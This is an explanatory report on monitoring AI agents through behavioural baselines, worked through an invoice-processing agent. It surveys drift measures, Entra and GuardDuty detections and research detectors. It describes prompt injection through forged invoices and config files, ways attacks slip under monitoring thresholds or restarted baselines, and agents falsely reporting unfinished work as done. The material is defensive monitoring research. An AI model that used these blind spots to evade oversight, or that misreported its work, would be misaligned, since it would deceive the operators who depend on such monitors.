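A declared purpose resembles the traffic profile that a camera's maker writes, and it needs no warm-up period. *KYA* ("Know Your Agents"; Quadri, 2026), an open-source system for supervising agents, treats an attempt to use a tool outside the approved list as the strongest single sign of misbehaviour. Such a list can't show whether the invoice agent used its payment tool for a legitimate invoice. A broader statement, such as "process supplier invoices", covers more cases, but somebody has to decide whether it includes searching ten years of correspondence.

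A company also can't declare a purpose for an agent it doesn't know about. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 66 per cent of respondents said they had clear guardrails defining what agents may do, but 82 per cent had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year.

For the invoice agent, it probably makes most sense to combine a declared list of tools and resources with a history for each type of invoice. The list catches actions that should never happen, even in the first hour, and the history catches permitted actions in unusual amounts.

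### Measuring a change in tool use

Suppose the wholesaler's agent normally devotes 60 per cent of its tool calls to searching, 30 per cent to reading and 10 per cent to writing. After an update to the model, the shares are 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, expresses the difference between two such sets of shares as one number:

D(new ‖ old) = Σ new share × ln(new share / old share)

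| Tool type | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.162 |
| Read | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 × ln(1) = 0 |
| Write | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.330 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.167 |

The result is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. It is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence of the old shares from the new ones differs, at 0.133 nats, so a team has to choose one direction and keep to it.

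The divergence doesn't show whether the change is harmful. The new model may save a short note after each invoice, which would explain the extra writing and might make the agent's work easier to check. Or the agent may be changing suppliers' bank details by following instructions in a forged document. Both cases produce the same divergence if the shares are the same.

The formula's result also doesn't depend on what the tools do. A different agent might start with 60 per cent searching, 10 per cent reading and 30 per cent writing, and move to the same 40, 30 and 30. Its divergence is also 0.167 nats, but its reading has tripled, and most analysts would worry more about a threefold rise in writing.

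Divergence also works poorly for rare actions. If the agent deletes records for the first time, the old share of deletions is zero and the divergence is infinite. The usual remedy is to assume a small old share, such as 0.1 per cent. If deletions then account for 1 per cent of calls and the other shares shrink slightly, the divergence is only 0.014 nats, a twelfth of the earlier figure. Yet a few deletions could do more damage than any number of extra notes, so a rule about deletions is a better safeguard than a measure of overall change.

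*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes using KL divergence to detect drift, a lasting change in behaviour, harmless or not. The software calculates it separately for tool calls and for transaction outcomes, and adjusts the thresholds because two tests would otherwise raise more false alarms than one. It also checks sequences separately, because a single transfer of $4,800 may be routine, while five in a row to the same account may be an attempt to stay below a reporting limit. The share of transfers alone would not distinguish these cases. The paper leaves measurement of the system's performance to later work.

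### How much difference is ordinary

A divergence of 0.167 means little until the team knows how much the shares vary by chance. If the agent's habits haven't changed and each call is independent of the others, statistical theory gives approximate limits for three types of tool:

| Tool calls in the recent sample | Divergence that chance exceeds one time in 20 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.150 nats |
| 100 | 0.030 nats |
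| 1,000 | 0.003 nats |

A value of 0.167 is barely outside the ordinary range with 20 calls, but more than fifty times the limit with 1,000. With that many calls, even a trivial change would count as significant.

Real calls are not independent, because an agent that searches once for an obscure order is likely to search again. The true limits are therefore higher than those in the table, and the team has to measure them. It can run the agent ten times on each of 30 old invoices with an unchanged configuration, then repeatedly draw random batches of 34 whole runs, about as many as the agent completes in a day. The divergence of each batch from all 300 runs shows how much an ordinary day can differ. The team might set the limit, called a variance floor, at the divergence that only one batch in 100 exceeds. A difference below this limit is not evidence of drift.

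The agent needs simulated tools for this exercise, as in Yagubyan's test, because with real ones it would prepare every payment ten times. The floor applies only to the kinds of invoice in the sample. It also limits what the team can detect, because an attack that changes the shares by less than the floor looks like chance variation.

Narayanan and Nagaraj show that a badly set limit on normal variation can cause many false alerts. Their method converts the agent's written reasoning into numbers that represent its meaning, then compares these with a reference of at least 500 runs for the riskiest agents, which the invoice agent would take about 15 working days to produce. A common shortcut splits the reference in half and uses the difference between the halves as the limit. This sets the limit too low, because averages over hundreds of runs hardly differ, while a small batch of recent runs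 can differ a good deal by chance. In a simulation with 17 agents, the shortcut flagged about 90 per cent of the highest-risk agents whose behaviour had not changed. When Narayanan and Nagaraj instead set the limit using batches like those in live monitoring, every unchanged agent passed and every drifting one set off an alert. The drift was artificial, so real agents may not separate as cleanly, but the shortcut's fault is arithmetical and would affect them too.

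Other quantities besides tool shares also need a floor. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency in outcomes, actions and resources such as time and cost, and measures consistency in actions by both their frequency and their order. An agent can be consistent in one of these but not another. For example, the invoice agent might always prepare the right payment, but at a cost that varies threefold.

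### Configuration hashes

When an agent's behaviour changes, analysts first need to know whether somebody changed the agent. They can check this quickly with a hash, a short code calculated from a longer text, because in practice any edit to the text produces a different code.

Quadri defines an agent by its prompt, model, tools and configuration. KYA puts the fields that affect policy into a standard format, so that differences in layout don't matter, and calculates a hash from them. If an engineer later adds a payment tool or swaps the model, the hash no longer matches the approved one. Quadri calls an edit made after approval without another review "definition drift". The check needs no behavioural history and works before the altered agent acts.

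If every log record carries the hash, the analytics software can also divide the agent's history by configuration. In the model update example, an analyst would see that the extra writing began with the first run under the new hash. This makes the update a likely cause, but it doesn't show that the writing is harmless. The hash also can't show how much an edit matters, because correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt changes the hash as completely as adding the payment tool does.

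The hash stays the same if the provider updates a model without changing its name, the agent's memory grows, or the supplier database returns results in a new format. Narayanan and Nagaraj address part of this gap by regularly asking the provider which model version is running, but this works only if the provider answers accurately. An attack through a forged invoice also doesn't change the hash, because the malicious text is in the agent's input and not in its definition.

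### Drift without a configuration change

How often unaltered agents drift is much less certain than some papers suggest. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the most specific figures, for groups of cooperating agents whose work gets worse over long use. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and the task success rate fell from 87.3 to 50.6 per cent.

All of these results come from a simulation. Rath modelled 847 workflows with the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and calls the drop in performance "projected". The paper's list of limitations makes this less clear by referring to data from financial services and to observation periods of up to 18 months, but the methods section describes those periods as simulated too. Marín and Chaudhary nonetheless cite the figures of 42 per cent and 73 interactions under a heading about observed data, to support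 a claim that agents left alone cross a safety limit within hundreds of operations.

To measure drift, Rath takes the first 20 interactions as the baseline and combines twelve measures, such as tool order and answer length, into a stability index over rolling windows of 50 interactions. In a quarter of the cases, drift appeared within 52 interactions, barely after the first full window ended. Some of that early drift could be ordinary variation between a small baseline and the runs that follow it, and Rath does not use repeated runs of unchanged agents to establish how much variation is normal.

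The mechanism Rath proposes is still plausible. An agent that reads its own earlier output can pick up a bad habit and reinforce it, and old material can crowd out what is relevant. A company can test for this by giving the agent the same 30 invoices every month and comparing the results with the floor. If the results differ, restarting the agent with an empty memory would show whether the memory is responsible.

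### When to restart a baseline

After an update, the old baseline may raise alerts about everything the agent does. If the team discards it, the agent goes through a new warm-up, during which misuse can become part of the new baseline. The decision should depend on both the hash and the behaviour:

| Configuration | Behaviour compared with the floor | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | within it | keep the baseline |
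| Unchanged | above it | keep the baseline and investigate |
| Changed with approval | within it | keep the baseline and record the new hash |
| Changed with approval | above it | review the difference, then restart the affected parts |
| Changed without approval | either | keep the baseline and investigate |

If the agent behaves differently under an unchanged configuration, restarting its baseline would remove the evidence. Restarting after an unapproved change would also remove the evidence, and an intruder who can edit the prompt could trigger a restart and act during the warm-up.

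Before the agent returns to work, the team can test an approved change by running the 30 stored invoices under both configurations and comparing the results. If writing also rises from 10 to 30 per cent in the test, the update explains the rise, and an engineer can look at what the agent writes. If writing triples only in live work, the cause is something else, perhaps the new invoices or an attack.

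A new model may change how many searches the invoice agent runs and the order in which it uses tools, but the agent still has no reason to access the personnel database. The team can therefore keep its lists of permitted resources and known addresses and relearn only the usual amounts and sequences.

Frequent changes can leave an agent without a finished baseline if each one restarts the warm-up. A 14-day warm-up would never finish if developers edited the prompt every ten days. The blending formula that Ghantasala and colleagues use for new employees can avoid this by starting with the old configuration's figures and giving more weight to the new ones as runs accumulate. With κ set at 100 runs, the new figures would have about half the weight after three days at 34 invoices a day. This suits small edits, but after a change of model the old figures could be misleading from the start.

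For an agent with memory, there may be no event that prompts a restart. Richard and colleagues recommend that test evidence about such systems have defined expiry conditions, and that a named person be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A security team could treat a baseline the same way, for example by letting it expire after 90 days unless the monthly test still gives results within the floor.

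## Baselines from an agent's sign-ins, resource access and model calls

An agent usually has to request an access token from an identity service before it can open a mailbox or a database, and it has to call a language model to decide what to do next. Both requests leave log entries in systems outside the agent, so a security team can learn a good deal about the agent without reading its instructions, its reasoning or the documents it handles.

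Suppose the wholesaler gives the invoice agent its own identity in Microsoft Entra and another at AWS, where it calls its model. Microsoft issues each access token for a single resource, so an agent that uses several systems typically requests several tokens, and the list of requests roughly shows which systems it has used. On an ordinary day, the invoice agent requests tokens for the invoice mailbox, the accounting system and the supplier database, and no request fails. It calls one model about 230 times, roughly once for each action.

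These records contain no invoice text, and a manipulated agent can't leave entries out because it doesn't write them. They also lack detail. The sign-in log shows that the agent opened the supplier database but not whose bank details it read. An agent's sign-in log also contains less information than a person's because, as Microsoft notes, agents usually don't present a second authentication factor, a managed device or a location.

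### Microsoft's agent detections

Entra ID Protection, the service that rates how likely an identity is to be compromised, has six detections for agents:

| Detection | What sets it off | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | the agent requests a resource it doesn't usually use | the agent's baseline |
| Sign-in spike | the agent signs in more often than usual | the agent's baseline |
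| Failed access attempt | the agent tries and fails to reach a resource it has no permission for | a refused request |
| Sign-in by risky user | the agent signs in on behalf of a user already rated as risky | the user's risk |
| Confirmed compromised | an administrator marks the agent as compromised | a person's verdict |
| Threat intelligence | the activity matches a known pattern of attack | past attacks |

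Going by Microsoft's descriptions, only the detections for unfamiliar resource access and sign-in spikes compare an agent with its own past behaviour. The detection for failed access attempts works more like a rule, since its description doesn't mention how often the agent normally fails. The risky-user detection may use a baseline of the user's behaviour, not the agent's. If somebody takes over a user's account, an agent acting for that user can be flagged as risky without doing anything unusual.

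None of the descriptions mentions the caller's network address, client software or the time of day. They also don't give the length of the warm-up or the size of a spike.

Harmless first visits to a resource could easily fill an alert queue. If a company has 200 agents and each gains one new resource every 20 working days, the agents will make ten legitimate first visits a day. If each raised an alert, they would use up the daily alert budget that Canale allows for an entire company. Microsoft doesn't disclose how many such visits its detection filters out.

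In May 2026 Microsoft ran all six detections offline, that is, after the sign-in. *Microsoft Entra ID Protection*, an independent log of edits to Microsoft's documentation, recorded no move to real time by August, but this is weak evidence because the log is incomplete. According to Kaseya's *Microsoft risky activities*, offline detections about people can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, while real-time ones take five to ten minutes. Microsoft gives no equivalent figure for agents.

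### From a risk level to a block

Entra uses the detections to assign an agent a risk level of low, medium or high. Microsoft warns that without a policy that acts on this level, Entra can record an agent as high risk and keep issuing it tokens.

The policy belongs to a feature called Conditional Access. When the agent requests a token, Entra looks up the policies that apply to the agent. If one blocks high-risk agents and this agent's risk level is high, Entra refuses the token. Microsoft's template applies such a policy to all agent identities and all resources. It starts in report-only mode so administrators can see the policy's effect before they enforce it.

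Conditional Access can only allow or block an agent. A person whose sign-in looks suspicious can verify her identity with a code from her phone and keep working, but an agent can't do this, so a false alarm that triggers a block stops its work until somebody intervenes.

Entra also runs this check only when it issues or refreshes a token. An agent that becomes high risk at 10:05 can keep using a token it received at 10:00 until the token expires, unless the resource supports Microsoft's faster check for certain events. Because of this delay and offline detection, the block is more useful for cutting a theft short than for preventing one.

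The block doesn't cover all of an agent's access. When the invoice agent acts on the clerk's behalf, the clerk is the subject of the token, and Entra applies the policies for users instead of those for agents. A risky clerk can therefore raise the agent's risk level, but a policy against risky agents won't stop the delegated request, so the company also needs a policy against risky users. An agent's user account needs its own policy too. If the agent reads the finance database with an API key, it never requests a token from Entra, so Entra can't add the reads to a baseline or block them.

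### Model calls in GuardDuty

Amazon GuardDuty already keeps baselines of ordinary API calls and has an optional plan for calls to language models. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*, a machine-learning model learns what activity is normal for each identity and each AWS account. The plan covers models that customers run through Amazon Bedrock or Amazon SageMaker AI.

AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* lists these features among those it profiles:

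- the API operation that the identity used to call the model
- the model it called
- the network address of the caller, and the organisation that owns the network
- the user-agent string of the client software
- the average volume of input and output, in tokens

Tokens in this sense are the short pieces of text that a language model processes, and have nothing to do with access tokens.

The plan can raise three kinds of alert:

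| Alert | Condition | Uses a baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous model invocation | a large departure from past calls, such as a new address or a model the identity has never called | yes |
| Cost harvesting | unusually high token volume, together with other unusual signals | yes |
| Direct prompt injection | a separate filter, Bedrock Guardrails, detects with high confidence a prompt that tries to override the model's instructions | no |

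In cost harvesting, an attacker sends long or malformed prompts to run up the victim's bill. It makes sense to require a second signal besides a jump in input volume, because ordinary work can also raise the volume. If a supplier attaches an 80-page contract to an invoice, the agent's input volume will jump, but the call will still come from the usual server and go to the usual model.

All three alerts have a default severity of low, whereas GuardDuty's older alert for unusual API calls, also in the "Impact" category, has a default of high. AWS doesn't explain the low setting. A plausible reason is that the deviations are often innocent, since developers try new models and engineers move servers. A team that reads only medium and high alerts will miss them. The wholesaler could treat these alerts as urgent for the invoice agent alone, because the agent's address and client software should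 change only when an engineer changes them.

GuardDuty collects the logs through a channel that it creates and the account owner can't reconfigure, so detection doesn't depend on the customer keeping the right logging on. The channel also carries events from Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for running agents. But none of the three alerts covers an agent's choice of tools. Each alert names the AWS identity that called the model, so two agents that share an identity also share a baseline.

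### Claims from Exabeam and Abnormal AI

Exabeam and Abnormal AI promise a wider view of an agent's behaviour but document it less fully. In *Exabeam Agent Behavior Analytics*, Chelmo (2026), a marketing director at Exabeam, argues that agents behave like workflows, so software should join related events into one session and judge the pattern. Chelmo says this reduces noise but gives no figures.

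The detections Chelmo names are narrower than the argument for them. All five concern guardrail violations, which occur when a prompt or response breaks a limit set for an AI tool. One fires on any violation, one on an abnormal number, and three on a user's first violation, with two of those judged against the user's department or organisation. They might expose an employee who has started trying to get round an assistant's limits, but they would miss an agent that reads too many supplier records without breaking any limit.

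Exabeam broadened Agent Behavior Analytics on 1 April 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam expands Agent Behavior Analytics to secure AI agents* (2026), the product now builds profiles of users and their agents from request volumes, token use, tool calls, web sessions and outbound activity. The company also says its detection library is five times larger than before, though the library's size does not measure how many attacks it finds. Steve Wilson, Exabeam's chief AI and product officer, said that subtle deviations matter because a compromised agent's activity will often look legitimate. That resemblance is also a reason to expect the product to miss some attacks.

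Abnormal AI announced on 24 September 2026 that it was extending its detection to AI agents. Its *News & Press* page summarises the extension as visibility and governance over a company's AI, control over the AI that employees use, and protection against AI-driven attacks. Blake (2026) writes in *Abnormal AI Expands Detection to AI Agents and Cloud* that the product, AI Agent Security, links each agent to its identities, permissions and resources, and can flag an agent that behaves unusually even if it stays within its permissions. The product was in private preview, and general release was planned for the last quarter of 2026. Abnormal AI's press releases up to its November survey of security teams don't announce that release.

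In March 2026 Abnormal AI said that Attune, its behavioural model, powered 85 per cent of detections on its platform. The figure comes from the company's internal analysis and measures Attune's share of detections, not the proportion of attacks the platform detects.

None of the four companies gives recall or a false-positive rate for its agent detections in its documentation or announcements. Microsoft comes closest to a claim about false alarms, telling customers that risk-based blocking affects only agents with anomalous behaviour and that "legitimate agents are unaffected". It gives no measurements to support this, and a legitimate agent can behave anomalously. Until figures are available, a buyer could run a small trial by using a test agent's credential from an unfamiliar machine, giving the agent access to a new resource, and counting the alerts on all agents for a month.

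### The invoice agent in three cases

The following outcomes are inferences from the companies' descriptions of their detections. Nobody has published a test of these cases.

| Case | Entra's agent detections | GuardDuty AI Protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen access token, used from elsewhere on the resource it was issued for | probably nothing | nothing | missed |
| Stolen Entra credential, used to request new tokens | unfamiliar resource, failed attempts, perhaps a spike | nothing | caught, possibly late |
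| Stolen AWS key, used to call models | nothing | anomalous model invocation | caught, at low severity |
| New supplier system, added legitimately | unfamiliar resource, perhaps a spike | nothing, unless the model or server changes too | flagged wrongly |
| Wrong payment through the usual tools | nothing | nothing | missed |

The theft takes up three rows because the outcome depends on what the thief takes. Suppose he copies the agent's access token for the accounting system and uses it at 02:00 from a rented server. He doesn't need anything more from Entra, so there is no new sign-in to compare with the baseline. Entra might detect this if he tried the token on a resource it wasn't meant for, which Microsoft gives as an example of a failed access attempt. Otherwise the evidence is the unfamiliar address in the accounting system's own log, and analytics software that reads that log could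 raise an alert.

A thief who has the credential the agent uses to get tokens can do more damage but is easier to detect. The thief will probably request customer contracts or personnel files, which the invoice agent has never opened, and Entra will refuse some of these requests. Detections for people can take 48 hours. If detections for agents can take as long, a theft that starts at 02:00 on Tuesday might not raise the agent's risk level until 02:00 on Thursday.

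The legitimate change produces much the same signals in Entra. The wholesaler buys a new system for supplier records, and an engineer connects the invoice agent to it. The agent requests a resource it has never used, signs in more often than usual while it copies records across, and fails a few times because the engineer forgot to grant a permission. If these signals add up to a high risk level and the blocking policy is on, Entra refuses the agent's next token request, and the agent stops processing that day's invoices.

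An analyst who checks the change record can clear the agent in two ways. "Confirm safe" removes the risk and trains the system not to flag similar activity, while "dismiss risk" removes the risk but still allows alerts on similar activity. "Confirm safe" suits the new supplier system, because the agent will use it every day. For a one-off copying job, "dismiss risk" would be better, since a thief might later copy records in the same way. The wholesaler could avoid the interruption by keeping the policy in report-only mode until the change is over, but the policy would not block a real theft during that period.

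In the last case, the agent prepares a payment from a forged invoice that lists a fraudster's account number. It requests its usual resources and calls its usual model with a prompt of ordinary length. Every feature that Entra and GuardDuty profile therefore looks normal, and neither profiles the amount or the recipient. GuardDuty's prompt-injection alert is unlikely to help, since a forged invoice need not contain instructions to the model. The wholesaler has to rely on the clerk, who must approve the payment and can ring the supplier on a phone number she already has.

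### Government guidance on monitoring agents

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on agents on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) includes a scenario similar to the forged invoice. An attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then approves payments through the agent without setting off alerts. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action. The scenario is invented, but it shows that the agencies don't expect identity logs to be enough to detect such an attack.

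They recommend monitoring running agents with "rules or behavioural baselines" to find unusual patterns and trigger alerts or pauses. They don't favour either method or specify a warm-up period, a threshold or an acceptable rate of false alarms. They also warn that detection models tuned to normal behaviour can miss someone acting under a stolen agent identity.

Most of the agencies' monitoring advice goes beyond sign-ins and model calls to cover prompts, tool calls, memory and internal reasoning. They ask operators to flag differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions, and to compare its current objectives with an approved specification before it acts. The agencies call this specification a baseline, though people write it in advance instead of having software learn it. Sign-in and resource logs still matter because the agencies want independent monitoring systems to check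 agents' reports against system logs.

The agencies acknowledge that this is hard because agents can work faster than people can monitor them, their tools may operate outside the monitored system, and long chains of reasoning produce very large and repetitive logs. A shorter July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again suggests alerts for anomalous behaviour, along with a way to interrupt or halt an agent.

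The joint guidance tells organisations to require human approval before any high-impact action, rather than rely on detection. It says system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact. It also advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that reads suppliers' bank details and prepares payments would be hard to fit within that limit, even if the clerk approved each payment.

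## Baselines from an agent's sequence of actions

Sign-in and model-call logs show which systems an agent used but not what it did in them. To learn that, the software needs a record of the run. Suppose the invoice agent matches an invoice to its order in four steps (the details are invented):

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read invoice | invoice 20871 | £1,840, order 5512 |
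| 2 | find order | order 5512 | £1,840, approved |
| 3 | look up supplier | supplier 4471 | account ending 204 |
| 4 | prepare payment | £1,840, account ending 204 | waiting for approval |

The simplest baseline uses only the order in which an agent calls its tools. If a detector also has each call's arguments and results, it can check whether the steps fit together, for example whether a payment goes to the account that an earlier supplier lookup returned. A gateway, a program that relays calls between an agent and its tools, can log all of this from outside the agent. The agent's own software can also log the text the language model writes between calls, including its plans.

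The remaining source of data is the language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes from the text of the run so far and uses to calculate its next words. A company can record activations if it runs the model on its own computers, but if it calls a commercial model over the internet, as the wholesaler does, it normally gets only the text.

A baseline of an agent's runs might have to detect three problems. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, sorts detectors by whether they look for failed execution, safety risks or both, but a security team also needs to know who caused the problem. In a failure, there is no attacker; the agent might, for example, give up on an invoice but report that it has finished. In manipulation by outside text, the agent obeys an instruction that somebody hid in an invoice. In misuse of a credential, a thief uses the agent's key without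 involving the agent.

### Rules and patterns from past runs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) describes a detector that learns from normal runs recorded at a gateway. One test agent directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of valid symptom terms, uses a triage tool to find which departments suit the patient, and gets a checklist from each department.

TraceAegis first gives each tool a level according to where it appears in past runs. The symptom list is at the top and the triage tool is below it. The department tools share the third level because their order varies. For example, a patient with ankle pain and anxiety might get either the orthopaedics checklist or the psychiatry one first. The software then splits each run into chains with one tool from each level, so this patient's run becomes two chains. A language model writes a rule for each chain and merges similar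 rules, such as those that send knee pain and arm pain to orthopaedics.

TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar chain. Otherwise, a language model compares the run's details with the rules. A run that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry fails this second check even though it uses tools in a familiar order.

Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 normal runs from the triage agent and constructed 300 abnormal ones, and did the same for a purchasing agent. Half of the abnormal runs have an unfamiliar sequence, caused by an improper request or a malicious tool result, and the rest have a familiar sequence with the wrong content. Using the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis detected 96 per cent of the abnormal triage runs with a precision of 97 per cent, and both figures were 93 per cent for purchasing. Without the learned rules, the same language model detected 78 per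 cent of the abnormal runs for triage and 76 per cent for purchasing. Splitting runs into chains helped most, and without it the F1 score for triage fell from 0.97 to 0.76.

The researchers also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's agent that searches for software vulnerabilities, while testers attacked the agent. In one attack, hidden text in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had checked its findings. TraceAegis found 132 of 140 deliberately altered sequences, a recall of 94.3 per cent. Liu and colleagues call this figure accuracy, but the calculation includes no normal runs. They don't report how many false alarms the company received.

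If the training runs include an attack, TraceAegis could keep treating the attacker's sequence as normal until somebody rebuilds the rules, because new runs can add relationships between tools but never remove any.

A much simpler summary keeps only the type of each action. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) codes each step as X (exploring), E (executing), P (planning) or V (verifying). The code depends partly on earlier steps. Reading a file normally counts as exploring, but as verifying if the agent has just written that file. The invoice run above would be X-X-X-E.

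Deng analysed eight days of real runs by a general-purpose agent. Of the 347 runs, 26 failed. Only one three-letter pattern, plan-explore-plan, had a statistically significant link to failure. It occurred in 42 runs, seven of which failed, so as an alarm it would have had a precision of 17 per cent and a recall of 27 per cent. With 64 possible three-letter patterns, one could easily pass the significance test by chance.

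The share of planning steps was a better clue to failure, at 23 per cent in failed runs and 12 per cent in successful ones. However, the agent's own language model labels the planning steps, so this measure depends on the system being monitored.

Deng also used such patterns to warn the agent during a run, for example after twelve exploring steps in a row. The success rate rose from 88.1 to 94.3 per cent after the warnings began. Deng had no control group, so easier tasks could explain some of the improvement.

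### Trained models that check a plan or a run

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, checks whether a plan suits its task. The detector is a recurrent autoencoder, a neural network that reads the steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and tries to rebuild them. It also converts the task description into 128 numbers. During training on 5,752 good plans, the network learns to place a task close to its own plan and far from other tasks' plans. It reduces a combined error:

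total error = matching error + 0.5 × rebuilding error

A plan is suspect if it is far from its task or if the network rebuilds it badly.

In the main test, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three invalid steps into good plans, such as a search for new apps to download in a request about a phone contract. On 836 altered plans and 1,000 good ones, Trajectory Guard had a recall of 91 per cent and a precision of 94 per cent. It also found 86 and 92 per cent of the bad runs in two outside collections, one of security tests and one of agent failures. Because those collections include no good runs, a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100 per cent on them.

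*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reads a whole run, including the agent's written reasoning and the result of each action, and also identifies the faulty step. The researchers made its training data by changing one step in a good run and having a language model continue from the error. Some altered runs fail, some take a pointless detour, and others carry on when the task is finished or impossible. The dataset pairs each altered run with its original, for a total of 63,484 runs. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on nine-tenths of these and kept the rest for testing.

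TrajAD had a precision of 83 per cent and a recall of 82 per cent. It scored 54 per cent on a stricter measure that requires both the right step and a description resembling the real error, compared with 6 per cent for Qwen3-4B before this training. TrajAD also did well on a type of task left out of its training data, but the same procedure had created the anomalies there, so it may have learned to recognise traces of that procedure. TrajAD needs labelled examples for training, and *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) points out that it also needs a language model for every check.

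*OpenClawBench* (2026) uses runs from real-world agents instead. Its detector, a language model with 12 billion parameters, classifies each run as normal or as one of five kinds of anomaly, such as an ignored error. After training on labelled runs, it outperformed GPT-5.4, which had no such training, on the runs of every agent model in the test.

### Distance from successful runs

Companies rarely have many labelled failures, so Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built a detector that uses only successful runs as its reference. It is meant to find silent failures, in which an agent leaves its task unfinished, raises no error and replies fluently. In one example, an airline's agent looks up a customer's details, then politely transfers the customer to a human without changing the booking.

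The test collection, SILENT-Bench, uses τ-bench, a simulation in which an agent serves customers of an airline or a shop. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state, regardless of what the agent told the customer. The main test has 660 runs by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and 64 of them succeeded. The customers are simulated, but the failures are the agent's own mistakes, not errors the researchers inserted.

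Just before each step, the detector records 4,096 activations from the model's final layer. It knows the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each one across the steps of the successful runs. The score of a new step with activations h is

z = √( [((h₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((h₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + … + ((h_d − μ_d)/σ_d)²] / d )

where d is the number of activations. The formula takes an ordinary z-score for each activation, squares it, averages the squares and takes the square root. A typical step in a successful run scores about 1. If there were only three activations, and they were 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations from their means, the step would score √(9/3), or 1.7.

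A run gets the score of its worst step. If five steps score 0.9, 1.0, 1.7, 1.1 and 1.0, the run scores 1.7. The average, 1.14, would largely hide the odd step. Naagarajan and Streif remove each successful run from the reference before scoring it, because a run compared partly with itself would look too normal.

The threshold also comes from successful runs, and a team might set it at the score that one in ten of them exceeds. The method needs no examples of failure, but the company must be able to tell which runs succeeded. The wholesaler could count a run as successful if the clerk approved the payment and no supplier later disputed it.

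Naagarajan and Streif report the AUROC (also called the AUC), which here is the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one.

| Basis of the score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated actions and text | 0.670 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 |
| Tool sequences absent from successful runs | 0.619 |
| Text embeddings | 0.551 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 |

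Activations were clearly better than transcript length and text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the agent's messages. They beat the number of steps by a smaller margin, and the planned statistical tests did not cover that comparison. The activation score partly reflects length, probably because a longer run has more chances to include an unusual step. After Naagarajan and Streif adjusted for length, its AUROC fell to 0.679.

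The judge was Mistral-24B, a language model that read each transcript and classified the run as a success or a failure. It labelled 99 per cent of the runs as failures, and its probabilities ranked them no better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif attribute this to missing information, because success depends on the database and a successful run can end with the same polite transfer as a failed one.

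Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found a similar limit on a newer version of τ-bench, where no judge's AUROC exceeded 0.65, but explains it differently. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification barely changed its AUROC (0.640 to 0.632). Advani concludes that judges have the information but fail to use it, partly because they rely on confident closing messages. Both studies used older models as judges, so current models may do better.

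The text embeddings' performance depended heavily on who was writing to the agent. In an earlier collection of 165 runs, where GPT-4o played the customers, the embeddings had an AUROC of 0.805. When a different model played the customers and the agent's settings stayed the same, their AUROC fell to 0.547, while the activations' AUROC rose from 0.781 to 0.810. The wholesaler could have the same problem with a text baseline if its suppliers changed the software that writes their emails.

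Some failures are easier to notice because a tool returned an error during the run. Naagarajan and Streif removed all runs with such errors from a combined collection, which left 73 failures and 62 successes with no visible sign of trouble. On these, the AUROC for activations fell to 0.624 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720), meaning that the detector would rank the failed run higher in only about six out of ten pairs of one failed and one successful run. Text embeddings scored 0.582, which was not distinguishable from chance.

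The detector also had trouble with confident wrong answers. Its AUROC on school arithmetic and financial questions ranged from 0.63 to 0.81, depending on the model and task. When an agent matches an invoice to the wrong order, the error may resemble these cases more than it resembles giving up.

A reference built from activations needs little data and tolerates some contamination. In the earlier collection, five successful runs worked nearly as well as 21. When failed runs made up 30 per cent of the reference, the AUROC barely changed, while the AUROC for text embeddings fell from 0.857 to 0.753. Most steps in a failed run are normal, so including the run hardly changes the averages. This result concerns agents that stop too early, and it may not apply to a reference contaminated by an attacker's runs.

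The reference applies to only one agent. If the company changes the model, the activations change too, and the detector needs a new set of successful runs.

### Rules that read no content

A rule that only counted steps scored 0.716 on SILENT-Bench, so any detector that reads the run should have to beat such a rule. However, whether failed runs are longer or shorter than successful ones can vary. In the airline runs, failures had longer transcripts, and length alone had an AUROC of 0.740. In the shop runs, failures were slightly shorter, and the AUROC was 0.456.

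A step's position is an even stronger clue when a detector has to name the faulty step. On three sets of runs in SILENT-Bench, always naming the last step was right 67, 88 and 96 per cent of the time, while choosing the step with the most unusual activations was right 31, 53 and 12 per cent.

The last-step rule does well because of how the labels work. When an agent gives up, no single action has ruined the task, so the label marks the point where it stopped, usually at the end. In the main collection, only 66 of 596 failures had a step after which the task could no longer succeed. On 38 failures of this kind from the other runs, the best position rule was right 44 per cent of the time and random guessing 43 per cent. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting a detector's lift:

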